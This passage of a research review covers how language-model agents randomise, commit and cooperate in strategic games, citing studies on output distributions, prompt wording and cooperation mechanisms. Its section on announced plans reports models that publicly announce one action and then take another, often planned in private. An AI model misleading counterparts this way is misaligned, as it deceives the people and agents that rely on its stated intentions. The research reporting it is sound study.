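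To measure how much an opponent could gain by exploiting a model's replies, Foster split each prompt's replies into two halves, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and scored that action on the other. Even with the tool available, an opponent could gain about 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against Gemma 4, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

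Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found that older models differed in how readily they randomised in a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses of different speeds and races each of them once. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every race, software offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could use or ignore. Two weaker models, including GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the offer even when the prompt explained the equilibrium. Stronger models, such as o4-mini, accepted it more often with that explanation, but only against other strong models. Against weak models, they exploited their opponent's habits instead.

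That is sensible play, though the evidence is thin, with only ten tournaments per pair. Such play also means that an agent's distribution can depend on its opponent's behaviour. A buyer who tests a supplier's agent with the same crude offer a thousand times may measure only how the agent treats crude buyers.

If operators know which mixture they want, Foster advises them to state it in the prompt and supply the tool. For this to work as a commitment, the counterpart must still verify the draw. Foster let the models request up to four random numbers per decision, so a leader could redraw an unwelcome result. The models showed no sign of doing this when the prompt stated the odds. Haiku, Luna and Gemini chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times, against an expected 166. But in that task they lacked the incentive to redraw that a negotiating agent would have.

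### What a leader loses when its agent cannot mix

Suppose the leader in the example game tells its agent to play D with probability 0.51 and gives it no random-number tool. If the agent behaves like the models above, it plays D every time. The follower still answers R, but the leader earns 2 instead of 2.49 and the follower earns 1 instead of 0.51. If the leader asks for 0.49 by mistake, the agent always plays U, the follower answers L, and each player earns 1.

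A follower that samples such an agent also learns more than the theory of mixed commitment assumes. Ten identical replies are good evidence of what the eleventh will be, so seeing the distribution is nearly the same as seeing the realised action. This doesn't harm a leader that wants to commit to D, but a leader playing rock-paper-scissors would usually lose because the follower could predict its move.

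Language models' difficulty with randomising could help both players in the trust game. Mixed-strategy simulation fails there because Bob would lower his robot's cooperation rate to 83.3%, but a language model told to cooperate at that rate would probably always cooperate. If Bob has no other way to randomise his robot's choice, the game becomes the one in which Alice learns the exact action and both players gain. A random-number tool would bring the problem back, so Bob may do better if Alice can see that his robot doesn't have one.

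### How wording changes the distribution

Small differences between a test prompt and the real one can reverse the result. In one of Foster's games, Gemma 4 answered immediately as the column player, with *k* = 8 and a base prize of $100. It chose Left in 2.5% of replies when the prompt labelled Left "F" and in 97.5% when the label was "Q", although the payoffs were identical and Left was listed first in both prompts. Averaged over all labels and orders, it chose Left in 20.8% of replies with a base prize of $10, 39.8% with $100 and 24.8% with $1,000, even though multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change the equilibrium.

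Reasoning made the models less sensitive to the actions' labels, but not to their order. When the payoffs favoured neither action, all six models chose whichever action came first in at least 96% of their replies as row player. Nemotron did the same in 95.5% of its replies as column player.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used this sensitivity to create opponents that would start with a probability of about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 of taking a given action. The paper tested all 325 pairs of capital letters as action names and kept the pairs that came closest to those probabilities. A supplier could set its agent's distribution in the same way, without a random-number tool.

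Familiar action names can affect a model's choices more than payoffs do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four older open-weight models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated in every round if they answered without reasoning. When the actions were called Circle and Square, their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, instead cooperated more with Circle and Square, in 72% of rounds compared with 2% under the original names.

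Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for where the effect arises by reading off which action Llama-3-8B would favour if its computation stopped after each of its 32 layers. The model favoured Defect through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer brought it down to 0.39. The late rise disappeared when they called the actions Circle and Square. They could move the model's probability of cooperating anywhere between 0 and 0.925 by fixing the strength of a single internal signal in one layer.

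A leader can use such a dial to set a mixed strategy precisely, but it gives a follower one more thing to check, because the operator can turn it without changing the prompt or the stored weights. The dial has so far worked only on the smallest model, and only for the probabilities of its next word.

Other parts of this account are less well supported. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the last layer's correction matches how the models behave when they reason aloud. But by their own figures, Llama-3-70B had the weakest correction of the three models compared and still defected almost every time it reasoned.

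They also conclude that models fail to play the equilibrium because a circuit triggered by words suppresses it, not because they lack competence. But their experiment with 48 random games and neutral labels suggests that the models lack competence too. The best model came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games and Llama-3-70B in none. In the twelve games whose only equilibrium is mixed, no model came near it. This agrees with Foster's finding that models fail to mix even when the actions are plain letters.

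Business language can make behaviour still harder to predict. Yang and Zhang rewrote matching pennies as a story about a start-up that chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a dominant rival tries to match it. The models were then less likely to look for the equilibrium and instead tried to outguess the rival. Their choices followed no clear pattern as the payoffs changed. Since real negotiations have this kind of context, frequencies from an abstract test game do little to predict behaviour in them.

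### Keeping announced plans

An operator could avoid probabilities and have its agent announce what it will do. In July 2026, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep such announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, publicly announced their actions one after another, and then chose their real actions after seeing every announcement. The announcements were not binding. After each round, the agents saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another.

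GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games. In the Diner's Dilemma, diners split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal. In El Farol, going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group goes. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. The other two games involved sharing a fishery and paying into a common pool.

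How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, even when all five agents ran on the same model:

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishery) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

In the cases with the most broken announcements, the models had already written more than 90% of the breaks into their private plans. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, since it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action. Still, a counterpart that could read these plans would have predicted most of the breaks.

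Agents sometimes break their announcements without trying to exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99, close to the full-cooperation payoff of 3. GPT-5.2 agents broke about as many by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. They earned 2, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive meal.

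An agent that reliably does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as an honest one. A counterpart needs to know how often each action follows each announcement, which it could learn from a record that pairs the two. But some agents' habits changed quickly, and a counterpart that relied on the first round would have misjudged both Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and more than 30% by the fifth.

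Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Llama behaved as if the others' announcements were binding, and ordered the cheap meal when they announced it. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved as if announcements were not binding, and ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Speaking last made it worse off in both groups. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds.

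Game theory supports GPT-5.2 and Claude here. The expensive meal is the dominant action, so an announcement of the cheap one is no more credible than a leader's non-binding promise to play D. When those two models played each other, they soon began to announce the expensive meal and then order it. This honesty made them easier to predict, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still did not cooperate and their payoffs stayed at 2.

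Other experiments have found fewer broken promises. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a contribution game in which a Qwen model broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok contributed little but almost never misled anyone about it. Willingness to cooperate and reliability are separate traits, and a counterpart needs only reliability to choose a best response.

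### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

If announcements don't bind agents, some other mechanism has to. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among six models in four games where each player gains by defecting. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, as well as older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o. In a single round with no such mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time.

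The models played under four kinds of mechanism. In the first, they played the same partners repeatedly. In the second, partners changed each round but could see each other's recent record. In the third, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan was public. In the fourth, they could sign a contract that set payments between them based on their actions. For mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, and all of them voted on which one to offer. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

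| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Record, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Record of the partner only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The results suggest that a few weak models caused most of the failures under repetition, mediation and contracts. GPT-4o, for example, averaged only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often failed to hand its decision to the mediator.

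Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences come from how the models used them. Mediators and contracts, which bind the players, worked best, and records, which only make past behaviour visible, worked worst. Extending the records beyond three rounds didn't help. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers who had no record, so an agent would gain little from building a reputation for cooperation with them.

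A contract also takes less information to verify than a mixed commitment. Suppose the leader in the example game signs a contract to pay the follower 1.5 whenever the leader plays U. D is then better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower answers with R, and the leader earns 2 and the follower 1. Anyone can check a single action against the contract without estimating a distribution or auditing a draw. But as with a pure commitment, the leader gives up the extra half unit from mixing.

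Contracts need someone to enforce the payments, however, and the models didn't always share the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, above the score for full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Each combination was run only three times, so the individual scores are rough.

### Showing a model its counterpart's distribution

No published experiment seems to have measured one language model's output distribution, shown it to another model and recorded the second model's response. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether a visible distribution works as a commitment between language models.

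Several experiments and models come close to letting agents observe each other's output distributions. *CoopEval* shows agents a few past actions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents see the whole program their opponent will run. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), a framework for leadership games between language models, the follower sees the leader's action but not its probability. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives models a score for how similar their counterpart is to them. Different models responded very differently to the same score, and which data the score was based on mattered little.

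The closest study is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026), in which open-weight models played repeatedly against an artificial opponent with a fixed mixed strategy. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, what it had inferred about that strategy. These estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked directly. The researchers then added the estimate to the prompt to give the model an explicit distribution to respond to.

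The models' choices changed a good deal, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve, partly because the order of the actions in the prompt affected their choices. The model often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was listed first, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was listed second. Writing the opponent's strategy into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Changing the model's internal estimate of that strategy had a weaker effect, and moved its play in the right direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

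Foster, Jang and colleagues, and Sobotka and colleagues all find models that have the right information but fail to act on it. Foster's models compute a mixture but don't play it, and GPT-4o can describe a distribution but not sample from it. The models in the May study form a reasonably accurate picture of the opponent but don't best-respond to it. This last failure matters most to a leader, because a commitment helps the leader only if the follower responds to it. A leader whose agent plays D 51% of the time needs a follower that reliably picks R over L for a gain of 0.02, and a model that favours whichever action comes first may not do that.

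Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could tell a model how many times in 1,000 trials its counterpart had played D, vary that number, and see whether the model switches from L to R as the number passes 500. They would need to repeat the test with L and R listed in both orders and with several sets of labels.
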